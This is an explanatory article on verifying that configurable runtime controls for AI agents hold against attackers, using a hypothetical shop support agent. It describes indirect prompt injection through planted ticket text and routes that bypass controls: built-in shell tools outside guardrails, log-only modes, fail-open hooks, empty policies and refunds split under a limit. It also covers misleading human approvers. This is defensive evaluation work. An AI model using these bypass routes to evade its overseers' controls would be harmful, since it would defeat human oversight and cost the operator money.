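# How to verify that configurable safety controls for AI agents hold under adversarial use

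## Configurable controls for AI agents and what it means for them to hold

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools to read files, send messages or run code. Because an agent can misuse these tools, for example by issuing the wrong refund, companies usually place a runtime control between the model and its tools. A runtime control is a component that allows, blocks, changes or escalates an agent's actions while it runs. In a configurable control, the vendor supplies the mechanism and the deploying organisation writes the rules, called the policy. An agent's governance layer consists of its controls, policies, approval steps and logs.

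Products of this kind are recent. Amazon's cloud division released one on March 3, 2026, and AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) says security teams can write rules for it without changing the agent's code. Another is Microsoft's open-source Agent Governance Toolkit, which allows, denies or holds each tool call for approval. Both provide a mechanism for applying rules but leave users to write the rules themselves. Determining whether the resulting controls stop someone who is trying to get around them requires a fairly exact understanding of what happens when an agent acts.

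### From a request to an effect

The example throughout is a support agent at an online shop. It can read customer tickets, send messages, issue refunds and run shell commands (typed instructions to a computer's operating system). Employees give it work. Customers write the tickets, but anyone posing as a customer can write one too.

Suppose an employee types "Deal with ticket 4312". The harness, the software around the model, sends that sentence to the model together with a list of the available tools. The model replies with a structured request that names a tool and its arguments, in this case the ticket reader and the number 4312. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that "The model never runs anything on its own." The harness parses the request, fetches the ticket, and sends its text back to the model along with the conversation so far. The model then returns either a final answer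 or another request, such as one for a $40 refund, which the harness handles in the same way. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same sequence in five steps and lists refunds for lost orders among the things a developer might let a model do.

An enforcement point is a place where a system intercepts an action and checks it against a policy. Microsoft's Agent Control Specification, an open format for stating where policies apply, defines eight: at start-up, on user input, before and after each model call, before and after each tool call, on the final output, and at shutdown. For the support agent, the most important one is just before each tool runs, because it is the last chance to stop a refund that the model has requested before the harness executes it. A check placed after the ticket reader could screen the ticket's text before the model receives it, but it would not stop a refund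 that the model proposes for some other reason.

Anthropic runs some tools, including web search and code execution, on its own servers. A call to one of these tools has usually finished before the customer's application receives any record of it, which is too late for the application to block it.

Here is the support agent's policy, in no particular product's syntax:

```
read_ticket     allow
send_message    allow if every recipient has a company address
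issue_refund    allow up to $100; above $100, ask a person
run_shell       deny
anything else   deny
```

The last line is a default deny, which blocks every action the policy does not explicitly allow. Without it, any tool added later would have no restrictions.

### The kinds of control, and what the operator can set

A rule-based policy engine, which compares each proposed call with written rules, could apply most of those lines. In Cedar, the open-source language behind AWS's product, each rule either permits or forbids. Its conditions can refer to the person on whose behalf the agent acts, the tool, and the arguments of the call, so the operator can set limits down to the dollar. The engine denies a call if no rule permits it, or if any rule forbids it, even when others permit it. Identical requests get identical decisions regardless of the order of the rules. *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock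 AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, from AWS, contrasts this with the unpredictability of the model.

That property offers less protection than it seems to when an attacker can supply part of the request. In AWS's example of a rule for bulk discounts, the customer's tier comes from a login token that the model cannot alter, but the order quantity comes from the model's own tool call. The engine compares that quantity with the limit without checking whether it is true. The support agent's refund rule is fairly safe here because the refund tool pays out the same amount that the engine checked. If the owner had waived approval for goods that arrived damaged and let the model fill in whether they were damaged, the rule would depend on whoever wrote the ticket telling the truth.

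Some rules also depend on more than the current call. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* covers a language called Dogwood, in which rules can use earlier events in the session, such as a prior approval or a running total, and a score that a machine-learning model produces in real time. The rules may therefore correctly allow a $40 refund early in a session and deny the same refund later. The engine is still deterministic if the session history counts as part of the input, but a rule that uses a model's score gives repeatable results only to the extent that the model does.

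Cedar skips any rule that it fails to evaluate. According to the Cedar documentation, if one error meant a denial, an application with 100 working policies could start refusing every request because of a faulty 101st. For the support agent, the effect of an error depends on how the message rules are written. If a single rule permits messages to company addresses, an error in it blocks all messages. But if one rule permits every message and another forbids outside recipients, an error in the "forbid" rule lets the agent send messages to anyone.

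Operators can use a guard model to detect whether a ticket contains instructions aimed at the agent, because nobody can write a Cedar rule for this. A guard model is a machine-learning model that judges whether an input, output or action breaks a policy. The operator chooses what it looks for, where it runs, and how confident it must be before the system blocks something. For example, a rule in AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* forbids a request when the model's confidence that the request contains violent content exceeds 0.7. A lower threshold blocks more legitimate requests and a higher one may let threats through, so AWS recommends collecting scores on days or weeks of real traffic before choosing. The guard can also be a general-purpose language model with a written instruction, like the example homework detector in OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*.

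A guard model built as a classifier with fixed weights should return much the same score each time it reads the same text, but one built as a language model that samples its answer may not. Either kind can also change its verdict when an attacker rewords a text without changing its purpose, which is more worrying for security. Microsoft also objects that classifiers often receive a piece of text in isolation, with no information about which tool is about to run.

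The policy requires a person to review refunds above $100. In OpenAI's Agents SDK, a library for building agents, the operator can mark a tool as needing approval. The run then records the pending call instead of executing it and returns a saved state to the application, which can resume the run once someone approves or rejects the call. Reviewers differ in their decisions, and the same reviewer may decide differently at the end of a long shift than at the start. AWS cites approval fatigue as a reason not to make human review the main control. The operator can adjust how many requests reach reviewers and what information they see. Lowering the limit from $100 to $10, for example, would send them far more requests. For sensitive cybersecurity work, OpenAI advises showing the reviewer the exact proposed action with only the context needed to judge it, and blocking the action if the review times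 out.

With sandboxes and network limits, the operator restricts which files, machines and network ports an agent's actions can reach, but not which actions the agent chooses. In IT Brew's *7 tried-and-true controls for agentic AI*, Meghan Hollis, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, recommends familiar tools such as network segmentation and firewall rules, and Aaron Beardslee of the security company Securonix says his agents may contact only "very specific ports to a very specific target". A firewall rule treats the same connection the same way every time, regardless of its purpose. If the payment server is on the permitted list, a refund of $5,000 gets through as easily as one of $5. A sandbox is far more useful against harmful shell commands, because it limits the damage if one runs despite other controls.

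The system prompt, a developer's standing instructions to the model, does not count as a runtime control. An agent told never to use the shell will often comply, but Microsoft points out that nothing enforces such an instruction, and that it reaches the model in the same stream of text as user input, retrieved documents and possibly an attacker's text.

### The attacker's way in

Prompt injection is possible because a language model receives commands and data as one sequence of tokens, the units it breaks text into, and does not reliably tell them apart. An attacker can therefore write text that the model treats as an instruction. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and types the text into the conversation. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts it in material that the agent will read while doing someone else's task.

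The support agent is open to the indirect kind. The attacker files a ticket that contains an ordinary complaint and a passage addressed to the agent. An employee with no bad intentions asks the agent to deal with the ticket. The harness fetches the text and adds it to the conversation, and from then on the attacker may control what the model requests next. If the shop let customers chat with the agent, the attacker could also try the direct kind.

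AWS concludes that a security design has to treat the model as an untrusted actor, partly because a model can propose a harmful action even when nobody is attacking. For testing, this means the controls have to handle any tool call the model could produce, including calls that no sensible agent would make.

How hard that is depends on who is attacking. A threat model is a description of what the attacker can see, change and try, and what they want. In one possible threat model for the support agent, the attacker can change the text of their own tickets but not the policy, the harness, the employees' requests or the tool descriptions. They receive no messages from the agent, because those go only to company addresses, but they can see whether a refund arrives. They can file a limited number of tickets. They want money they are not owed, other customers' data, or a command run on the shop's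 machines.

Each of those lines can be wrong for a particular deployment. For example, Microsoft warns that a malicious tool server can hide instructions in its tool descriptions, so a shop that connects its agent to other people's servers has to move tool descriptions to the list of things an attacker can change. The threat model should also include what the attacker knows about the defence. Assuming that the $100 limit is secret would be unwise, because an attacker can learn a good deal about it by seeing which refunds arrive.

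A tester may also assume a stronger attacker than a ticket writer, one who dictates every tool call. If the controls prevent a harm even then, they also prevent it when the attacker must first persuade the model, provided that the stronger attacker could write the same tickets too. Passing a test against the ticket writer doesn't show that the controls would stop the stronger attacker, because the model may have simply ignored the planted text, in which case the test barely exercised the controls.

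### A claim that a test can refute

"Our agent is secure" is not something a test can refute. A usable claim has to name its conditions:

> Under configuration C and against attacker A with budget B, harm H occurs at a rate of at most p, and benign task success stays at or above u.

In symbols,

$$\Pr(H \mid C, A, B) \le p \quad \text{and} \quad S(C) \ge u,$$

where $S(C)$ is benign task success, the share of legitimate tasks that the agent still completes with the controls on.

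C is everything that could change the outcome: the model and its version, the harness, the tools, the policy, the thresholds, the approval procedure, and the mode in which each control runs. If any of these changes, the existing evidence is about the old system, and someone has to argue that the change doesn't matter before applying it to the new one. A comes from the threat model. B is the attacker's budget, in tickets, hours or money, and the claim has to include it because the odds of a successful attack are very different with one ticket and with five hundred. H has to be an event that an observer can check, such as "a shell command from the agent ran", rather than an internal state such as "the agent was compromised".

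The rate p needs a unit, such as one ticket or one whole attack that uses up the budget. The condition on u rules out a policy that denies everything, which achieves p = 0 but is useless to a shop. In an example with invented numbers, the support agent's owner might claim that an attacker who files up to 50 tickets gets a shell command to run in at most 1 of 100 such attacks, while the agent resolves at least 90% of ordinary tickets.

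Now suppose that the harm has happened. Some action had its effect, and there are only four ways for that to come about, each of which answers one of these questions with a no:

1. Does the action reach the control? It may have gone round it.
2. Is the policy right? The policy, correctly applied, may have allowed the action.
3. Is the decision right under attack? The policy may have ruled the action out, and the control approved it anyway.
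4. Does a denial take effect? The control may have denied the action, or returned no decision, and the action ran regardless.

The list is exhaustive, so the rate of harm can be no higher than the sum of the four failure rates, and an excellent answer to one question does not make up for a bad answer to another. In the support agent, any one of the four can fail while the other three hold.

The policy denies use of the shell, and a control that received a shell call would deny it every time. But if the developers attached their check as a "tool guardrail" in OpenAI's Agents SDK, it would not receive calls to the built-in shell tool. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails*, these guardrails apply to function tools that the developer defines, and the built-in shell tool does not go through them. A planted instruction could then lead to a shell command without any control checking it or any entry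 appearing in the control's log. AWS's product has a similar limit, since it covers only the tool traffic that passes through AWS's gateway.

The refund rule can be enforced correctly and still fail to do what its owner wanted, which was to stop any large sum from leaving without a person's knowledge. Suppose the attacker's ticket leads the agent to issue twelve refunds of $90 each, for a total of $1,080. The engine checks all twelve and would have enforced a denial, but it correctly finds each refund below $100. A limit on the running total would have caught this. Dogwood can express such a limit, but a policy that considers each call separately cannot. Smaller mistakes are also easy to make. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* states a requirement that refunds be "limited to $500 or less" but gives a rule that tests for less than 500, so a refund of exactly $500 fails. That mistake slightly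 reduces benign task success without weakening security, but the same mistake in a "forbid" rule could allow a call that should be denied.

An attacker might submit a ticket with a detailed, false story about a double charge, leading the agent to propose a $900 refund. As the policy requires, the refund goes to a reviewer, who could stop it by rejecting it. But the agent's summary repeats the false story, and the reviewer, who has approved dozens of honest requests that day, wrongly approves this one. A guard model in her place could also make the wrong decision if the attacker wrote the text to mislead it.

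The last failure occurs when a control correctly denies an action but the action runs anyway. AWS lets operators attach a policy engine in a log-only mode, so that they can observe its decisions on real traffic before enforcing them. In this mode, the engine records each denial but the gateway doesn't enforce it. If nobody switches the mode, the shop's log will list shell commands as denied even though they all ran. Timing can cause the same failure. Input guardrails in OpenAI's SDK run alongside the agent by default to save time, so the agent may already have used its tools when a guardrail triggers.

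A control can also fail because it crashes. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lets an operator attach a script, called a hook, that checks each tool call. Anthropic warns that on most events a hook that fails or times out does not stop the action, so a policy script with a mistyped path "lets everything through" unless the operator has set failures to block. Strands Agents' *Agent Governance Toolkit*, which connects Microsoft's toolkit to another agent framework, also lets the operator choose what happens after an error, and one option is "proceed". A tester has to check whether the command ran, because examining only the decisions a control returns will miss all of these cases.

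## What a vendor's list of controls shows and what it leaves out

Before a company tests a product's controls, it will probably see the vendor's control list, a table that matches the product's features to named risks. For agents, vendors such as Microsoft take the risks from the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which a security community published in December 2025. Microsoft has published such a table for its Agent Governance Toolkit, along with a specification of the toolkit's policy engine and a page of known limitations, so a reader can check the table against Microsoft's account of how the product behaves.

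### Ten risks and the people who chose them

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is best known for its lists of common flaws in web applications. Its generative-AI project announced the agentic list on December 10, 2025. According to OWASP (2025), more than 100 researchers, practitioners and technology companies contributed, and a review board evaluated the list. The board included members from bodies such as the European Commission and NIST, the US standards agency. The list is meant to help organisations find and reduce the risks of agents, and OWASP calls it "a clear starting point".

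The board also had members from companies that sell agents or protection for them. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) lists two leaders of Microsoft's AI red team (staff who attack the company's own systems to find weaknesses), a security manager from AWS, and the technology chief of Zenity, an agent-security company. These people see real attacks, and the list would probably be worse without them, but vendors therefore helped choose the risks they now present their products as addressing. Palo Alto Networks, another collaborator on the list, claimed "mitigation coverage across all 10" risks in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 Is Here* (2025), which has the same date as OWASP's announcement.

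The list of ten agentic risks is based on expert judgement and uses incidents as illustrations. Sotiropoulos and colleagues name an incident for six of the ten. For a related list about language-model applications, OWASP (2026) also compared its experts' ranking with thousands of recorded incidents. The agentic list predates that comparison.

### Microsoft's table for its toolkit

Microsoft released the toolkit on April 2, 2026, as seven packages. Agent OS is the policy engine. Agent Mesh gives every agent a cryptographic identity and a trust score from 0 to 1000. Agent Runtime sorts agents into privilege levels, like a processor's, and can shut an agent down. Agent SRE cuts off agents that keep failing. The other three collect compliance evidence, verify plug-ins, and apply policies during model training. The shop's support agent would depend mainly on Agent OS.

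Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* calls the product "the first toolkit to address all 10 OWASP agentic AI risks" and names a feature for each risk. A day later, Help Net Security's *Microsoft releases open-source toolkit to govern autonomous AI agents* (2026) repeated the mapping without reporting any test of it.

Microsoft's compliance page *OWASP Agentic Top 10*, dated March 2026, marks all ten risks "Covered". Microsoft's undated reference architecture, *OWASP Agentic Security Initiative (ASI 2026)*, version 1.0, gives lower ratings, with eight risks marked "Full" and three "Partial". It warns at the top that it is an internal self-assessment and not an audit. It covers eleven risks because Microsoft includes Agent Untraceability, which is not among OWASP's ten.

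| OWASP risk | Feature in the launch post | Feature and rating in the reference architecture |
|---|---|---|
| Goal hijack | Classifier that judges intent | Text patterns that block incoming messages: Full |
| Tool misuse | Limits on each agent's capabilities, gateway for tool calls | Lists of allowed and denied tools: Full |
| Identity and privilege abuse | Cryptographic identity with trust scores | Removal of personal data, roles in the policy: Full |
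| Supply chain (compromised tools or plug-ins) | Signed plug-ins | Fixed list of permitted tools, no inventory of software components: Partial |
| Unexpected code execution | Privilege levels with resource limits | Code checker that flags unsafe functions: Full |
| Memory and context poisoning | Majority vote among several models | Tamper-evident log, no sandbox for memory: Partial |
| Insecure communication between agents | Encrypted protocol | Identity check before one agent hands over to another: Full |
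| Cascading failures | Cut-offs for failing agents, reliability targets | Cut-offs for failing agents, rate limits: Full |
| Human-agent trust exploitation | Approval steps, with several approvers where needed | Log for reviewers, no approval step: Partial |
| Rogue agents | Privilege levels, falling trust score, kill switch | Behaviour monitor, quarantine: Full |

The ratings differ on three of OWASP's ten rows, but the features differ on most of the ten, which matters more to a tester. For goal hijack, the launch post lists a classifier, the compliance page lists the policy engine's check on each action, and the reference architecture lists a filter that looks for set patterns in incoming messages. An attacker would try to get past each in a different way. The filter also may not check the support agent's tickets at all, because Microsoft describes it as working on inbound messages, and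 a ticket arrives as the result of a tool call.

Unexpected code execution has a similar problem. Privilege levels limit what code can do while it runs, but the code checker examines the agent's source code for dangerous functions. It could pass the support agent's code and still do nothing about a shell command the model generates later.

### What lies behind a filled row

A feature can work exactly as the vendor describes and still address only part of a risk. On the compliance page, Microsoft illustrates its defence against goal hijack with an agent that has a read-only policy and tries to delete a database. The engine blocks the deletion, and a comment in the code reads "goal hijack prevented". But the attacker has still redirected the agent, which can do anything the policy allows.

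Microsoft states elsewhere, in *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries*, that the toolkit does not detect indirect prompt injection that corrupts the agent's reasoning, and does not recognize when individually allowed actions add up to something harmful. In Microsoft's example, an agent is allowed to read a database and post to Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent could post the customer list in a public channel, and the engine would allow both steps.

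The support agent's twelve refunds of $90 are a harm of this kind. Microsoft suggests capping the number of tool calls as a partial remedy, and the default cap is ten per request. With that cap, the agent could still read the ticket and issue nine refunds before the engine stopped it, so the attacker would get $810 instead of $1,080.

A listed control may also be turned off. According to the limitations page, the toolkit allows every action if no policy is loaded. A developer could add it to an agent, forget the policy files, and see a dashboard that reports the agent as "governed" while the engine enforces no rules. Microsoft's *Agent OS Policy Engine* (2026), a draft specification of May 16, requires every conforming version to behave this way. The draft also allows any action that matches no rule, unless the operator has changed the default, and treats an empty list of allowed tools as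 permission to use all tools.

Microsoft's compliance page says the engine enforces "deny-by-default", which is hard to reconcile with a blank policy file allowing actions by default. The engine does have a strict mode that denies by default, and Microsoft recommends it for production. Microsoft's *OWASP ASI Policy Mapping*, from May 2026, also describes three starter policies that deny by default, for healthcare, finance and general software services. A company that begins with a starter policy therefore gets the opposite default from one that begins with a blank file, yet both could cite the same row marked "Covered".

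By contrast, AWS's Cedar engine denies access by default. ServiceNow's *Deny-by-default ACL configuration* (2026) describes a platform that also refuses agents access unless a rule explicitly permits it, but only on "freshly reset instances", so a customer with an older installation would have to check whether this default applies.

A policy that the engine loads and enforces may still fail because of how the customer wrote it. Suppose the shop keeps the permissive default and writes a rule that denies refunds when the field "amount" exceeds 100. If the refund tool calls that field "total", the draft specification requires the engine to treat the condition as false and raise no error, so the rule never applies and a $5,000 refund goes through. As with a faulty Cedar rule, the same mistake in a rule that permits refunds would only block them. The draft also doesn't specify what happens when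 a rule compares a number with text. Since the toolkit exists in five programming languages, the same policy might behave differently in two of them.

The draft is less clear about errors. It requires the engine to deny an action when evaluation fails, including when there are problems communicating with an outside policy engine such as Cedar. But under another clause, the toolkit skips any outside engine that returns an error and applies the default action if they all return errors. The two clauses may cover different kinds of error. A team that runs Cedar rules inside the toolkit would benefit from breaking one on purpose and checking how the toolkit responds.

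No row on the two pages cites an attack on the feature. The reference architecture supports each rating with a list of source-code files, which let a reader confirm that the feature exists. That is weak evidence that the feature works, because Microsoft reports two incidents that it traced to trust checks whose code simply returned "true". It also reports that outside researchers worked out lists of blocked patterns from the source code, and it advises keeping such rules in separate configuration files.

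Microsoft also cites more than 9,500 automated tests. Such tests are good at catching software that departs from its specification, but they are less useful when the specification itself is flawed. For example, an engine that allows everything when it has no policy would pass a test written from the May draft, while one that refuses would fail.

The vendor also decides which list to use and what counts as covering a risk. Microsoft's red team works from a different list, a taxonomy of failure modes that it first published in April 2025 and revised after a year of attacks on deployed agents. *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* describes seven additions. Some, such as goal hijacking and supply-chain compromise, correspond to rows in the OWASP table. Others have no row of their own, including images or screen elements that carry hidden instructions to an agent, and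 agents that reveal their tool names or what triggers an approval request. These could fit under OWASP's broader headings, but readers could then infer even less from a tick there about what the vendor had examined.

A count such as ten out of ten also gives every risk the same weight, although attackers don't exploit them all equally. Mondaq's *Every AI Agent In Your Enterprise Needs A Human* cites figures from Microsoft's 2026 Digital Defense Report on attacks against AI workloads in its cloud. Over 90 days, malicious links that passed through model and tool outputs made up 52% of the observed attack activity, while abuse of tools and agents made up 12%. A product with one weak row could therefore be a poor choice or a good one, depending on which risk that row covers.

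### Whether later versions changed the limits

Microsoft wrote the limitations page before version 4.0 came out. On June 2, 2026, it released the Agent Control Specification, the format with eight enforcement points, to address some of those limits. Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification* describes the format as the policy layer of version 5.0. It is easy to confuse with the Agent Control Standard, a separate project that began at Zenity and later moved to OWASP. Futurum's *The Hard(er) Challenge in Agent Governance Is Authorization* notes that the two share an acronym and appeared six days apart.

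The new layer lets a policy take earlier actions into account, but each check is independent, and Microsoft says the host program must pass in anything the policy needs to know about the session. The shop's developers would therefore have to keep the running total of refunds themselves and pass it in correctly each time. They would also have to label confidential data at its source before a policy could stop it from reaching the wrong channel.

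For indirect prompt injection, an operator can attach a classifier and write a policy that uses its result. This is better than having no place for such a check, but the protection is only as good as the classifier. Microsoft also specifies that the new layer fails closed when it can't process a policy or the evidence for it. The May draft already required the engine to deny on most errors. A missing policy is a different case from a broken one, and Microsoft doesn't say in its announcement of the new layer what happens when an enforcement point has no policy attached.

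In June 2026, Microsoft's *Changelog* page on the project's website contained only a notice that documentation was coming soon, so a buyer could not use it to find out what each release had changed.

### The approval row

Human-agent trust exploitation is the risk that an agent's confident, polished explanation leads a person to approve something harmful. Microsoft's launch post lists approval steps as a defense against it, which is odd because the attack takes place at the approval step. In the earlier example, the attack worked only if a reviewer believed the false story about a double charge. The step is still worth having, because without it the $900 refund would need no one's approval. But a buyer who knows only that a product has approval steps still knows very little about whether reviewers will make the right decisions.

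Microsoft offers more than a simple approval prompt. Its compliance page describes requests that expire and critical actions that need more than one approver. A second approver helps if the two judge the action separately, but adds much less if both read the same misleading summary from the agent.

It is hard to tell whether the toolkit has an approval step. The compliance page lists a source file for an approval workflow, but Microsoft writes in the reference architecture that no such workflow is built in and suggests that customers add one. The May draft has an approval setting that is off by default. When it is on, the standard component denies every tool call. A rule in the draft has four possible outcomes: allow, deny, block (another name for deny), and allow with a log entry for later review. None of these sends the action to a person for approval.

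These accounts may all be accurate, since the file on the compliance page belongs to an extension that the reference architecture may leave out. The new Agent Control Specification adds an "escalate" outcome, which would let a policy trigger a review. To a buyer, though, "Covered" could mean a queue with two approvers or a log that someone might read afterwards.

Microsoft's red team reported in June 2026 that getting round human approval was the failure it had exploited most consistently.

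GitLab, which makes a software development platform, documents a comparable control in more usable detail. Its help page *Agent tool governance* describes how an administrator can set each tool to run silently, to ask the user first, or to be unavailable and hidden from the agent. A copy of the page on a self-hosted server adds that, by default, tools that only read run silently, while tools that write or delete ask first. A tester can check each of these statements, for example by calling a delete tool and seeing whether the prompt appears.

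The two copies of GitLab's *Agent tool governance* differ on where the control applies. On the public page, GitLab says that the control covers flows, which are automated sequences of agent work. In the self-hosted copy, GitLab says that it does not enforce the rules for flows on the machines that build and test software automatically. The copies may describe different versions of the product. The difference could affect whether a destructive action needs anyone's approval, but a row reading "human approval: yes" would be the same in both cases.

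### What lists are good for

A control list is still somewhat useful. Zenity's Michael Bargury praised OWASP's list for creating "a shared language". For example, if one vendor advertises "intent protection" and another "semantic firewalls", a buyer can at least ask both what they do about goal hijack.

A list also makes omissions easier to notice. Microsoft filled the supply-chain row of its reference architecture by acknowledging that the toolkit does not scan software components for vulnerabilities and recommending other products that do. The support agent's owner could check the ten risks in the same way and find, for example, that nobody had considered who can write to the agent's memory. Microsoft's red team recommends using its own taxonomy this way, calling it "a threat modeling tool, not a compliance checklist". It advises builders to ask whether each failure mode can occur in their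 system, under what conditions, and which control would detect or prevent it.

Published limits are the most valuable part for a buyer, because they are close to test instructions. A buyer can test the warning about missing policies in minutes by starting the agent with no policy files, having it request a harmless action that the policy was supposed to forbid, and seeing whether the action happens. Microsoft credits that warning to a red-team analysis by an outside company, Periculo, and credits two other entries to outside analyses, so publishing the toolkit's code and documents has already improved the account of its limits. It would be a mistake to hold the contradictions between those documents against Microsoft and then buy from a competitor that published only one table, since a single table has no other document to contradict it.

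### One row as a testable claim

The approval row on Microsoft's compliance page consists of the risk's name, the word "Covered" and the words "Approval Workflows". For the support agent, with invented numbers, its owner could replace it with this:

> The shop runs a stated version of the toolkit with a policy that denies by default and a queue that holds each refund above $100 until a reviewer approves it. An attacker who knows these rules and files up to 50 tickets in a week gets more than $100 that they are not owed in at most 1 of 100 such attacks. The shop still pays at least 95% of honest refunds above $100 within one working day.

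The harm is the total amount refunded, so an attacker who splits the money into $90 refunds to avoid the queue still counts as successful. The tester has to measure that total in the payment provider's records. According to Microsoft's limitations page, the toolkit's log records what an agent attempted and whether the toolkit allowed it, but doesn't verify the outcome.

The short version of the configuration leaves out details that the owner has to specify. One is which component holds the refund, since the standard one in the May draft would refuse it outright. The owner also has to specify what the reviewer sees, such as the agent's summary or the customer's payment history, and how many requests the reviewer handles in a shift. Three refunds on a quiet morning, all from the tester, don't reproduce the reviewer's workload in December, so the tester should mix the false claims into a normal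 day's honest ones.

The tester should also repeat the attacks with the queue switched off, so that refunds above $100 go through without approval. If the attackers still get no money, the tester can't credit the approval step with the first result.

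## Measuring whether every action reaches a control

An approval queue can stop a refund only if the request passes through it. The same is true of the support agent's other controls, so a tester should find out which actions reach a control before measuring how accurate its decisions are.

In their 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder call this requirement complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." They apply it to start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation. They also note that normal use won't reveal a mistake that opens an unwanted path, because normal users don't try such paths. A support agent that has run for a year without an incident may therefore still have an unwanted path.

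Developers can be wrong about whether every action reaches a control, even in systems they wrote. *Governed MCP* (2026) describes an operating system that checks agents' tool calls in its kernel, the core that carries out programs' requests to use files, processes and the network. The author first claimed that the system checked 100% of 123 paths, but a later version reports 16 paths with no check. Ten of them arguably need none, because they only read information or touch nothing that the policy governs. The other six can store data, fetch it or pass messages. The author withdrew the claim and now says the system checks every path only for tool calls and one other group of functions.

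### What each position offers

A control's position determines which actions reach it and how much information comes with them. The support agent's controls can sit in three main positions. A gateway is a separate program between the harness and the tool servers, which are the programs that provide tools. A check inside the harness runs just before the harness carries out a tool call. A check in the kernel runs when any program makes a system call, which is a request to the operating system.

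Suppose the agent requests a refund of $5,000. The gateway receives the tool's name and the amount, so it can apply the $100 limit. The harness also has the session's history, so a check there could consider earlier events too. In the kernel, the refund appears only as a process connecting to the payment server and writing data. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management(AARM)* (2026), a specification for runtime controls, lists calls such as "connect" and "write" as the data available at this level. A kernel rule based on them can block connections to the payment server but can't check the refund amount.

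When an agent acts indirectly, a check in the kernel can detect actions that a check on tool calls misses. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu et al., 2026) gives the example of an agent that runs a script it wrote earlier, which then commits code to a repository. The check on tool calls receives only the request to run the script, while the kernel check can receive the launch of every program the script starts, including the one that makes the commit.

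Zheng and colleagues also examined how much context it takes to enforce a rule. They found 1,361 policies in the instructions that developers had written for coding agents in 64 popular software projects. Of these, 83% concerned something observable at system level, such as a command or the contents of a file. Within that group, 26% were specific enough to enforce as written, 64% required knowledge of the project, such as which command runs its tests, and the rest depended on the current task. A language model did most of the classification, and people reviewed a sample of 100 statements. A shop's rules may well divide differently, but the $100 limit would be among those that need context, because system calls don't identify refunds.

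The AARM specification therefore treats kernel controls as a backstop for controls that have more context and forbids vendors from claiming compliance based on kernel monitoring alone.

Some research systems try to supply the missing context. *AgentBouncer* (2026) intercepts system calls before the kernel executes them. If a preset profile doesn't cover a call, a language model judges whether it is safe and necessary for the agent's task. The decision then depends on a model's judgement again, with the weaknesses of any guard model. To save time, AgentBouncer stores each decision for the rest of the run, and the model can extend permission for one file to everything in the folder that contains it. Saltzer and Schroeder advised being sceptical of stored permissions. If the support agent reads a malicious ticket after the model has approved a folder, the old approval still applies.

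*Kairos* (2026) isolates the agent so that all its input and output must pass through one monitor, whichever tool or program produces it. The monitor can only approximate where the data behind an action came from, so if it had to allow or refuse each action immediately, it would either block legitimate work or let attacks through. Kairos can instead hold an action back, for example by keeping file changes in a staging area. A message to an outside party is harder to handle because it cannot be recalled, so the monitor has to delay it before sending.

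### Fifteen paths and eight designs

None of this shows how much a deployed product covers. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari U, 2026) presents a framework to measure that. The researchers and two AI models first drew up a list of 15 action paths, the routes by which an agent's actions can take effect. Each proposed candidates and reviewed the others' proposals until they all agreed. This is a reasonable way to draft a taxonomy, but it doesn't guarantee a complete list, and a missing path would make every control's coverage look better than it is.

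They then worked out what controls in different positions should check on each path. The gateway column below describes their most complete gateway setup, with all tool servers behind the gateway and a firewall blocking other network traffic.

| Action path | Gateway | Harness | Kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool that works only in the harness's memory | No | Yes | No |
| File or network operation issued directly by the harness | No | No | Yes |
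| Program started by a tool call | No | Yes | Yes |
| Program that keeps running after the call ends | No | No | Yes |
| Direct network connection | Prevented | No | Yes |
| Request through a local helper program | No | No | Yes |
| Call to a tool server over HTTP, the web's protocol | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Call to a local tool server through a pipe | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Call to a local tool server by another local channel | Yes | Yes | Yes |
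| Tool that itself calls a tool server | Depends | No | Yes |
| Work handed to another agent | Depends | Depends | Yes |
| Job submitted to a scheduler | No | No | Depends |
| Model output applied without a tool call | Depends | No | Yes |
| Request to a tool server other than a tool call | Depends | No | Yes |
| Request from a tool server back to the harness | No | No | Yes |

Similar actions can reach different checks. If the support agent starts a program and waits for it to finish, the harness's check on the tool call covers that program. If the program keeps running after the call ends, the harness has no further chance to check what it does. "Depends" means that the answer varies with how the developers connected the parts. For example, a gateway can check work handed to another agent only if that agent's calls also go through the gateway.

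The kernel column shows what a control in the kernel could check. An actual kernel control checks only the operations for which its developers have installed hooks, which are the points where its code runs. Zheng and colleagues likewise promise only that ActPlane checks every event delivered to a configured hook.

Toyoda and colleagues grouped real deployments into eight designs. One has no control. Three use a gateway, of which one covers only HTTP tool servers, one adds a firewall, and one also puts the local tool servers behind the gateway. Three use the harness, of which one relies on its own permission checks, one combines those checks with a gateway, and one runs a policy engine within the harness process. The last uses a kernel control. They also classified existing products, mostly from documentation, and found that gateways formed the largest group and only ActPlane enforced agent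 policies in the kernel.

### How guardscope tests a control

The test begins with the control's source code. For each path, an analyst looks for code that could intercept the action, then labels the path checkable, not checkable, conditional or uncertain, citing the files that support the label. These labels predict what the control can check but don't show that a particular installation checks it.

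guardscope then starts the harness and the control and sends one action that the loaded policy must deny. Measurement begins only if the control refuses the action and the denial appears in its records. This readiness test would catch several of the failures described earlier, including a toolkit that allows everything because someone forgot the policy files. Without the test, a control that had not finished starting would look like one that attackers had bypassed.

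Next, guardscope replays a fixed set of 15 actions through the harness. These actions exercise only four of the 15 paths. Seven are tool calls to HTTP or local tool servers. The other eight write files, start programs, read credentials or open network connections outside the tool-call channel. No language model takes part, so each run contains the same actions.

During the run, a separate sensor called Tracee records activity in the kernel using eBPF, which runs small monitoring programs inside the kernel. The component under test can't select or change the sensor, and guardscope requires a report that the sensor is healthy. Without the sensor, guardscope still runs but labels the results self-reported and unverified.

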